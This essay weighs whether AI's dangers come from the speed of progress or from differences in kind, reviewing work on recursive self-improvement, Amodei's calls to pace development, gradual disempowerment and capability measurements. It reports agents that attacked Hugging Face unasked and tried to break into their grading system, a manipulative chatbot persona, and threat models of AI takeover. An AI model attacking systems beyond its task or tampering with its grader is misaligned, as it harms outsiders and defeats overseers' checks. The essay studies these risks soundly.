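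This history does not prove that rapid progress threatens human survival. No earlier burst of invention wiped out humanity, and before 1945 hardly anyone had reason to think one could. Nor can older discoveries show that AI is dangerous just because they led to it. Michael Faraday's work on electricity, for example, helped make computers and eventually AI possible, but calling his work dangerous for that reason assumes that AI is dangerous. The compressed century avoids this circular reasoning when people use it to ask how well anyone could make decisions at that speed, but it does not show how likely that speed is.

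MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably speed up research sharply. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. They argue that research as a whole will speed up once AI's share of the thinking rivals the human share. They expect the largest gains in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

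### Whether people can speed up too

AI may also help people respond faster. AI Impacts' main objection to the speed argument is that the pace at which humans can take part in events is not fixed, and that AI will probably raise it. A government facing a new weapon could have AI analysts study it overnight, draft rules and look for loopholes.

How much AI can speed up a response depends on the steps it cannot shorten. Suppose a response takes 100 days, 80 for analysis and 20 for people to argue, consult and vote. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the whole response takes 28 days. That is about 3.6 times faster, but the events may have sped up tenfold. Even instant analysis would leave the 20 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about superintelligent advisers, who might help significantly but would still have to wait for people to think and for institutions to follow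 their schedules.

People could save the remaining days by letting AI make the decisions as well. They might then keep up with events, but they would give up the involvement that Grace's argument was meant to protect. However, AI Impacts notes, in discussing a related argument, that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task, even when it makes many of the decisions. They can set its goals beforehand and check the results afterwards. Checking afterwards is enough for a spam filter, because a lost email seldom matters much, but not for a decision that nobody can reverse.

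The order of events also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will come before any AI that is both superintelligent and aligned, and that some solutions are possible only before such AI arrives. For instance, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner will have less reason to agree, and better advice at that point cannot restore the opportunity.

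MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude only that such fast progress would pose distinctive challenges, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up. They do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. It would also bring cures and wealth sooner, so a person can accept everything in their thought experiment and still want a century of progress in a decade.

### How a faster pace could do harm

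Economists have begun to list the particular ways in which pace might matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled how AI could speed up its own development. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In the simplest version of their test, three quantities multiplied together must exceed one:

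- the percentage by which AI algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of extra research effort;
- the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1 per cent of extra AI capability;
- the percentage by which capability rises for each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. For the process to be self-sustaining, the effect of capability on research must then be more than about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think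 the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the process is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger, and they stress that their inputs are very uncertain.

If such an acceleration did begin, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to differ from ordinary AI progress in speed, and they describe five consequences. One is higher *transition costs*. If an occupation shrinks over 40 years, employers can mostly wait for people to retire, but if it shrinks as much in four, most of those people must find other work mid-career. They mention the "China Shock", the rapid rise in Chinese imports that put many American manufacturing workers out of work, as a case in which some economists think speed raised these costs.

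Another is *institutional inertia*, where laws, regulators and democratic procedures fall behind. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. A brief lag could then have permanent effects, because a legislature that has lost its independence may never pass a law it would otherwise have passed two years late.

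Speed could also widen power imbalances between companies or countries. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival. If progress becomes ten times faster, six months will contain what used to be five years of progress, so the same lead would give the company a far larger advantage. Its rival might use AI to catch up faster, in which case the gap in months would shrink.

They also expect *uneven progress*, with breakthroughs first in mathematics, software and other fields where answers are easy to check, and slower gains in messier ones. Finally, sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place, which would make *misaligned AI* more dangerous.

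Cunningham and colleagues present these effects as plausible but do not estimate their size. Most of them would apply to any sufficiently fast technology, and the China Shock did not involve AI. The exception is the risk from misaligned AI, which speed worsens but does not create. Someone who expects AIs to be well aligned has no reason to fear that risk at any speed.

### Slowing down to gain time

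Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks this last danger is serious enough to justify slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He calls this process recursive self-improvement, says it is starting to happen across the industry, and fears it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate does not contradict him, because AI can speed up its own development without doing so enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

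Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, people have less than a year to prevent this.

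Governments rarely act that fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act at all.

Amodei did not always think slowing down would help. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems clearly enough to study, and he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express'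 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, align models better, understand what happens inside them and test them for longer.

On this view, a year of delay would help more at some stages than at others. During a delay in 2023, researchers would have been studying the wrong systems, and a delay after a disaster would come too late. The argument also depends on alignment being a problem that people can largely solve with another year or two of work. If it would take 50 years, or if nobody can solve it, the same delay would mostly postpone the harm.

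Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate. His company competes with those he wants to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. He also says that companies could keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, which would benefit a company near the front. But his interests don't make a year of safety research less useful.

Amodei wants to slow the development of AI and speed up the institutions that deal with its results, so that the institutions can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried more that regulators would delay medicines that AI may help invent than that they would miss the medicines' dangers. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he wanted agencies to start preparing to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. In *We Must Pace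 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went on to propose legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still rejected a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

### Earlier accelerations

Anyone who thinks speed is the main difference has to explain why people coped with earlier accelerations. By Hanson's figures, the world economy grew about 60 times faster after the move from farming to industry. That was a larger jump than the tenfold one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and it did not end whatever control people had over events. Mowshowitz, unlike Hanson, thought our ability to adapt was already borderline.

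One possible explanation is that the earlier jump started from very slow growth. A farming economy that doubled every 900 years grew by about 2 per cent in a 25-year generation, too little for most people to notice. An economy that doubles every 15 years more than triples in that time. People notice this, but most large changes still take longer than an election, a court case or a child's schooling. Another tenfold increase would fit 40 years of change into the four years between American presidential elections. That would be a reason to expect trouble this time if some human tasks cannot safely be done faster. Robert Kennedy's remark about Cuba suggests one such task, but the argument depends on there being many more.

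A better explanation may be that people made the earlier changes themselves. The people MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, who are awake for 100 minutes a day, would struggle to respond to the twentieth century's inventions, but they could not have produced them either. As long as people did both the inventing and the adapting, their limits slowed both. AI that does the inventing would remove the human limit on invention but not the one on adaptation.

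Even so, an invention changes little until somebody uses it, so Hanson's old limit, the rate at which people absorb new ideas, could still hold however quickly AI produces them. People who think speed makes the difference therefore have to show that the dangerous changes can happen without waiting for people to adopt them. For example, a swarm of agents can break into a company's computers before anyone there knows it exists, whereas a new medicine helps nobody until doctors prescribe it.

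## The view that AI differs in kind at any speed

Even if AI took five hundred years to get from today's chatbots to machines that can do all the work people do, and parliaments had time to debate each step, some people would still expect the change to end badly. They think that an AI could come to value things no human could, that AI systems inherit their traits in a way people never have, or that a society run by machines would have no reason to look after humans. None of these problems depends on speed, though speed might make each of them worse.

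### What human biology rules out

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), defends a more cautious version of Grace's suggestion that biology limits human values but not an AI's. He thinks human biology at least biases people very strongly towards certain values, even if it doesn't set hard limits, and that AI systems need not share those biases. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values.

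A bias can matter nearly as much as a limit. A society could teach parents to care no more for their own children than for anyone else's, but it would have to teach this again in every generation, because each child is born with the same bias. An AI's only default tendencies are those its developers and training data gave it.

According to Lantz, Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past human societies. Hanson asked whether Mowshowitz was reasoning that most random futures must be good because most random pasts were. Mowshowitz answered that those pasts were acceptable because of specific features of biological humans. If so, history is reassuring only about futures that still include biological humans.

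Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who expects a superhuman AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, thinks the range of possible minds is far wider than the human one. As Aaronson described the position to Hanson, Yudkowsky and his followers are less afraid that something different will replace people than that something trivial will, filling the universe with molecular squiggles that nobody would value. They rely on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so an AI would not adopt goals that people recognise just by becoming more intelligent. *Instrumental convergence* holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as energy and materials. An AI with a trivial goal would therefore still compete with people for the things they need to live.

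We can't infer which minds developers will build from the huge range of possible ones. Most possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, but few library books are, because authors don't pick letters at random. Aaronson made much the same objection. He did not know what it would mean to choose a random point in the space of values, and thought the practical question was which values would turn up in the AIs people are likely to create. He also had trouble imagining an uninteresting mind clever enough to take over the world, though he allowed that this might be his own inadequacy.

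### Hanson's replies

Hanson's main reply is that people are making AIs in their own image. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He writes that most of these genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People want AIs to share their world, so they are giving them tendencies toward laughter, friendship, art, markets and law, and AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these on. He told Grace that ChatGPT does care about Star Trek versus Star Wars, because people made it care. When Grace said it could pretend to care for a short time, Hanson replied that its descendants really will care.

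This disagreement could go unsettled for years, because an AI that cares about people and one that imitates caring well would behave the same wherever there is human behaviour to imitate. Both would know how to treat a rival fan, for example, because people have written plenty about it. They may behave differently in situations that no human has been in, such as having a million copies of themselves and no need of other people.

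Hanson also doubts that biology confines humans very much, because they are so malleable. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes and disagrees with, Hanson adds that genetic engineering will let people vary even more, and he sees no obvious limit to how strange a world of ems could become. He told Aaronson that people who fear AI have to assume that AIs will evolve beyond the bounds of reason while some inner core keeps human descendants within those bounds.

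If Hanson is right about ems, biology protects people only as long as nobody can change it. An em starts with every bias of the human brain it copies, but someone could edit those biases out, and competition might reward them for doing so. The important distinction would then be whether a mind can be edited, and some of our descendants may have editable minds, as AIs do.

Humans and AIs may start from similar values, but biology keeps pulling people as they are now back toward where they started. Suppose a society's values move one unit in a random direction in each generation. After 100 generations they will typically be 10 units from where they began, and after 10,000 generations 100 units. Now suppose that biology also pulls them 2 per cent of the way back in every generation. The typical distance then levels off at about 5 units. These numbers are invented, but they show how two societies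 could start with the same values, change by equally small steps, and end up very different. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson found that people could not give a reason for trusting human descendants more than AIs. A biological pull of this sort would supply that reason.

It would also be a weaker reason in a fast-changing world. If culture changed 50 times in each generation while biology still pulled only once, the distance would level off at about 35 units instead of 5. That helps Hanson's case, since even human biology would constrain a rapidly changing society only loosely.

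In another reply, Hanson told Aaronson that laughter, anger, love, law, markets and language exist because they are useful to the people who have them, so some version of each should survive in any future society. He admits, though, that some values may be "spandrels", by-products of evolution that serve no purpose. When Grace asked whether enjoyment and conscious experience might be among these, he said there was little to say about consciousness because nobody can ever see physical proof of it. Grace would consider a future that kept markets and law but lost enjoyment close to the worst case.

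### How far human morals vary

If biology does pull people back, all societies should share some values. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for societies that reject basic moral rules. They theorize that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together, and they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven things: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess.

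They tested this on 60 societies, drawn from every major region, in a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of living among a people. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year. Searches for passages on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the authors read them all and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

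Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by anyone, though seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

The method made positive results easy to find, because the coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They also disagreed quite often at first, scoring 0.58 for agreement overall and 0.14 for fairness, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled these differences by discussion. All the disagreements were over whether a paragraph counted at all, never over whether it was positive or negative. The records covered an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, so we don't know what many of these peoples thought about the rest.

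Societies can agree that something is good and still disagree about how much it matters. Curry and colleagues found 18 cases in which these rules conflicted, half of them between helping one's family and helping one's group, but they did not measure which rule people usually put first. Earlier surveys they review show more variety. Taking revenge is a duty or expected practice in 48 of the 80 cultures with data, and vengeance by a whole kin group is legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral imperative in 38. Hanson's visitor from antiquity would find that we still approve of respecting our elders but do it much less. A slave-owning society could also sincerely praise fairness without thinking that it owed fairness to slaves.

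There does seem to be a common core of values, as Grace suspected, but it is loose enough to allow the enormous variety Hanson sees in history. The seven rules do not include happiness, which was Grace's example of a core value.

The study cannot establish whether the common core comes from biology or from the problems every human group has to solve. If it comes from the problems, AIs that dealt with one another might arrive at some of the same rules, which is roughly Hanson's point about function. Rules about property and repaying favours, for example, could be useful to anyone who trades. Care for one's children rests more on shared genes, a reason AIs would not have.

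Even if AIs arrived at the same rules, people might benefit little. In the game theory behind the study, one solution to a dispute over a divisible good is to split it in proportion to each side's bargaining power. The shares are equal only when the two sides are equally strong. If the good can't be divided, the weaker side gives way to the stronger. AIs could therefore treat each other according to a morality we would recognise, yet leave very little for people who had nothing to bargain with.

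The evidence from these 60 societies also reveals little about change over long periods. The sources date from 1704 to 2009, half of them from 1967 or later, and Curry and colleagues compared societies with each other rather than following any of them over time. Opinion surveys cover many people, and Curry and colleagues cite World Values Survey responses from over 65 societies as evidence that people widely approve of helping kin. But no such survey goes back more than about a century, and Hanson and Grace were arguing about thousands of years. More fundamentally, everyone in these studies had an unedited human brain, so the studies can show how far culture has changed people with such brains but not how minds without them would change.

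### What AI systems have shown so far

An episode from early 2023 suggests how a trait can take hold among AI systems. Some users of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat found that it would slip into a character that called itself Sydney. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the character as emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity, and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text on which developers trained later models. Other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust the models they sell to prevent this.

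Hanson could point out that Sydney was not alien, since volatility and defensiveness are ordinary human failings that the model had presumably learned from human writing. But nobody at Microsoft would have picked this personality for a search engine, and customers did not select it either. Kulveit and colleagues regard Sydney as an early example of a cultural strain that spreads partly because machines can represent and reproduce it easily. This is a single case, and it did little harm.

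The ease of producing Sydney is also a reason not to read too much into the values a language model expresses. Few people would change temperament because a stranger had spoken three sentences to them. If a short prompt can change the values a model expresses, its answers to a questionnaire are evidence about the model under that prompt, and much weaker evidence about what it would do with more power or after further training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had presumably learned from a lot of human writing about right and wrong, and still tried to break into the system that was grading them. This shows that training an AI for a role can leave it doing things its employer never wanted, though not that the agents' values were inhuman, since human students cheat in exams too.

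All of this concerns the first few generations of AI. Hanson expects later ones to differ from us far more. He complains that people compare AIs of the very far future with today's humans, when they should compare AIs and humans of the same period. That is fair, but nobody has evidence for a comparison in the far future. Even if observations of current models confirmed all of Hanson's expectations about the next ten years, we still wouldn't know whether anything would pull AI values back if they drifted over the next thousand.

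### Copying, editing and retraining

Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years of training and nobody can copy it directly, whereas a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power and quickly retrain it for a new task. They give this as a reason firms will adopt AI. Much of this argument is about speed and cost, like John Clark's 1998 argument that machine evolution would be Lamarckian. But copying would make a difference even if developers released a new version of an AI only once in a generation.

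One difference is that copies of an AI share their faults. Suppose a government gives an illegal order to 100 officials, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. If the government replaces them with 100 copies of one AI that all respond alike, the chance is 5 per cent. The true gap would be smaller, because real officials influence one another and copies of an AI can behave differently when they see different information. Still, the differences between officials who grew up in different families provide some protection against illegal orders without anyone having to design it.

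Another difference is that a developer can change an AI without persuading it. A human culture changes when people teach, argue and imitate, and each child or adult can resist. Retraining an AI changes the system that would resist. This also alters what selection acts on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to lose them, but a habit in an AI model survives as long as developers keep it or later training data contain it, even if it benefits no one.

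Editing could just as well keep values steady. A stored copy of a model does not drift, and a developer who dislikes the latest version can go back to an earlier one, which no society can do with its young people. Mowshowitz might welcome that, though Hanson told him that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished. Whoever controls the copying has far more influence over the next generation's values than any parent or teacher has had, and whether the outcome is bad depends on who that is and what competition forces them to do.

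### When institutions no longer need people

Some writers think people could lose their influence just by being less capable than AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) begins with AI systems becoming much better than humans at making decisions. People then hand most decisions over to them, and the systems are capable enough to take others through manipulation. "Better" can mean wiser, cheaper or faster, so only one version of the argument is about speed. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humans to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he cannot tell from an interview which applicants would look after him and which only seem as if they would.

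The heir is in danger because some of the applicants are dishonest. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their civilisation even if every AI followed its instructions. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
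3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Each system affects the others, so trouble in one spreads.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not be able to secure even their basic needs.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI does the work, workers will no longer receive most of the money. This can happen without any company intending it. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't, and people will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear,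 which makes replacing them even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

People might become richer and lose influence at the same time. Suppose workers earn 60 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 2,000 and their share falls to 6 per cent, they will earn 120, twice as much as before. But if land prices rise 20-fold along with the economy, workers will be able to buy only a tenth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence despite greater wealth *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* when people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same land, energy and materials.

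Owning shares or land, as Hanson advises, would help. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that the benefit would last. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Rulers who need educated workers and willing soldiers have a reason to offer schools and political rights, and even a dictator needs guards who will not turn on him. AI could supply the revenue, administration and force instead. Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states* as a partial precedent. These states have income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can be less attentive to them.

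Rentier states are useful but imperfect evidence for the argument. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. Every oil state also still needs human police and soldiers, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed nobody.

**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but those that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an imperfect safeguard. If AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas among themselves, a belief could keep spreading even while it ruined human communities.

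Kulveit and colleagues explain why the obvious remedy, using one of these systems to correct another, may fail. Suppose that people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing AI companies. They can buy food again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Their welfare then depends on their political influence, which AI is weakening too.

Hanson's claim that AIs will resemble us does not rebut this argument, since AIs could share our values and still make us unnecessary. In his conversation with Aaronson, he came close to accepting the worry. They agreed that the near future looks reasonable if AIs stay in a tight feedback loop with the people who build and buy them. Hanson then said it was more plausible than a foom that AIs might become a large part of the economy and start to dominate where everything goes.

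A better objection is that people never had the control they are supposed to lose. Garfinkel notes that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging, or that slavery and disease should spread. He argues that as long as there is strong competition or random drift, no generation really gets to choose the future. He suggests describing the danger more precisely, for example that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, or that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world. He writes that people in *The Matrix* may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but much less over their own lives.

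Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds despite this objection, because it requires only that systems which treated people too badly eventually failed for lack of people, not that anyone steered history. Garfinkel's examples show that this protection was weak, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. But even a weak protection can keep harm from becoming permanent.

It is harder to say whether losing this protection would be a difference in kind. Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries, so losing one more occupation is nothing new, but workers' bargaining power does not shrink in proportion to the number of jobs. If a port that once employed a thousand dockers now needs ten, those ten can still close it by going on strike. Dockers lose that power completely once the port needs none of them, however slowly that happens. One possible remedy is to keep some people in positions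 the system cannot do without. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies and countries will gain by evading it.

### The separate claim about faster culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate argument. Even if human tastes still decided which ideas succeed, AI could make culture evolve much faster by generating and testing huge numbers of variants. Companies already run experiments to see which version of a page holds people's attention. AI could search far more thoroughly for whatever exploits human weaknesses, and refine conspiracy theories or extreme ideologies until they spread as well as possible. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests might give way to something more immediately appealing.

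Societies learn to defend themselves through what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness people slowly developed towards spam and online propaganda. This learning takes time and usually some painful experience, so new dangers could arrive too fast for it to keep up. Slowing AI down would give people longer to learn, but it would not make governments and companies need people again.

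### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this sort leave out the people who would fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off conflicts long before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such a social break a *social singularity*.

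He is right that history is full of resistance, and that many forecasts fail because they extend a trend without allowing for people's objections to it. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might not notice the process and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while protest would become less effective against a state that needs fewer people and can watch them more closely. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while workers, soldiers and voters are still needed. Conflict would not guarantee a good result either, since the winners might be those who had automated the most.

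People may also find it hard to see what they are resisting. A worker who loses a job knows it, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that losing influence over culture is different, because culture forms the preferences people use to judge it. If AI gradually changed what people find meaningful or worth protecting, they would feel that their wants had changed, and might never feel that they had lost anything. This could explain a lack of protest, but it is difficult to test, because people would say they are content whether they had been quietly captured or had changed their minds for good reasons.

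The change could also begin well before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that humans will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams won because they were more efficient, even though their work expressed values that people working without AI would not have chosen, important work would drift away from human values while humans were still doing it.

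A slower pace might not help much. Someone who lived through the whole change in twenty years could compare the end with the beginning and object. If the change took five hundred years, nobody could do this, because each generation would judge its own small step by standards that earlier steps had shaped. Aaronson thought people would accept a change of 1 per cent per generation, and he may well be right. But if *Memetic Capture* is right about culture, their acceptance would be very weak evidence that the change was good for them.

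## The view that AI is ordinary technology, and the measured pace of change

Hanson, Aaronson and Kulveit disagree about what AI will do to society, but each can imagine it doing a great deal within one lifetime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect profound effects, comparable to those of electricity, but spread over decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be little of the compressed change that the other three debate.

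Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates things that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or company to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later adaptation, and names what slows each stage down:

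| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising companies, changing laws and norms |

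Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rearranged the factory around many small motors, which took decades even though the motors worked from the start.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back the earlier stages. Developers have used up most of what AI can learn from the internet, he says, so it must now learn by doing, which it can only do where people use it. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, illustrates this by comparing Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero. After about 20 years of development, Waymo's cars could not yet take passengers on freeways or in snow, because each advance had to be tested in field trials. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Whether AI develops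 more like Waymo or AlphaZero depends on the task. A computer can check a proof or run a program without any users, but it takes time to find out whether a new way of teaching children to read works.

### What the view allows

In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that their thesis does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory builds it, which gives people many chances to shape the outcome. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. Evidence that people and institutions were changing faster than before could therefore refute it, but rising test scores could not.

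Slow change can still be hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predictions about AI technology up to 2026 proved remarkably accurate, while those about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Most observers did not expect chatbots to flatter people into delusions, and the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote. They conclude that governments should build *resilience*, the ability to absorb and correct harms they did not foresee. The response rate therefore matters to their view as well, because a government that relies on fixing problems after they appear needs to notice them in time.

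"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even then it doesn't expect superintelligence, because a system cannot remove outside obstacles, such as laws or the time a clinical trial takes, by improving its own design.

### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This *time horizon* was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March.

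METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, or 2.2 times as fast. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, only about a third of one doubling. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, still roughly one and a half times as fast as the long-run rate.

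METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The horizon may have doubled several times since March, or progress may have slowed, and this measure could not show which.

A horizon also describes tasks that a model completes only half the time, a success rate far below what most employers would accept. If a project needs three such tasks to succeed in a row, and no one corrects mistakes in between, it will succeed one time in eight. Narayanan's gap between capability and reliability is therefore present even before customers start learning to use the model.

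The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet, because harder tests can be added to it. The best score went from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year.

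Both measures show that progress sped up by a factor of between one and a half and just over two, starting around 2024. Neither shows further acceleration since then. The index also doesn't show the drastic speed-up since about the summer of 2026 that Amodei described, but it may be too early to see, since a few months of unusual progress would be hard to detect from so few models. Index points also have no natural unit, so the progress behind the last ten-point gain may have changed more in the world than the progress behind the previous one.

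### AI doing AI research

Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, because each index point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent needed. This finding depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. The 15 per cent figure assumes that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled.

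Both sides of the comparison could move a good deal:

- **The threshold.** Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Epoch's Anson Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year across the whole development process. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.
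- **The return.** The 9 per cent rests on the Anthropic engineers' fourfold estimate, but METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 index points would be 2 to 4 per cent a point. Labour is also only one part of research, alongside the computing power for experiments, so even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain to research as a whole.

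The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If AI is becoming more useful to researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues think, the latest models contribute more per point than the average. Their conclusion is more likely right than wrong, but a moderate change in one input would be enough to reverse it.

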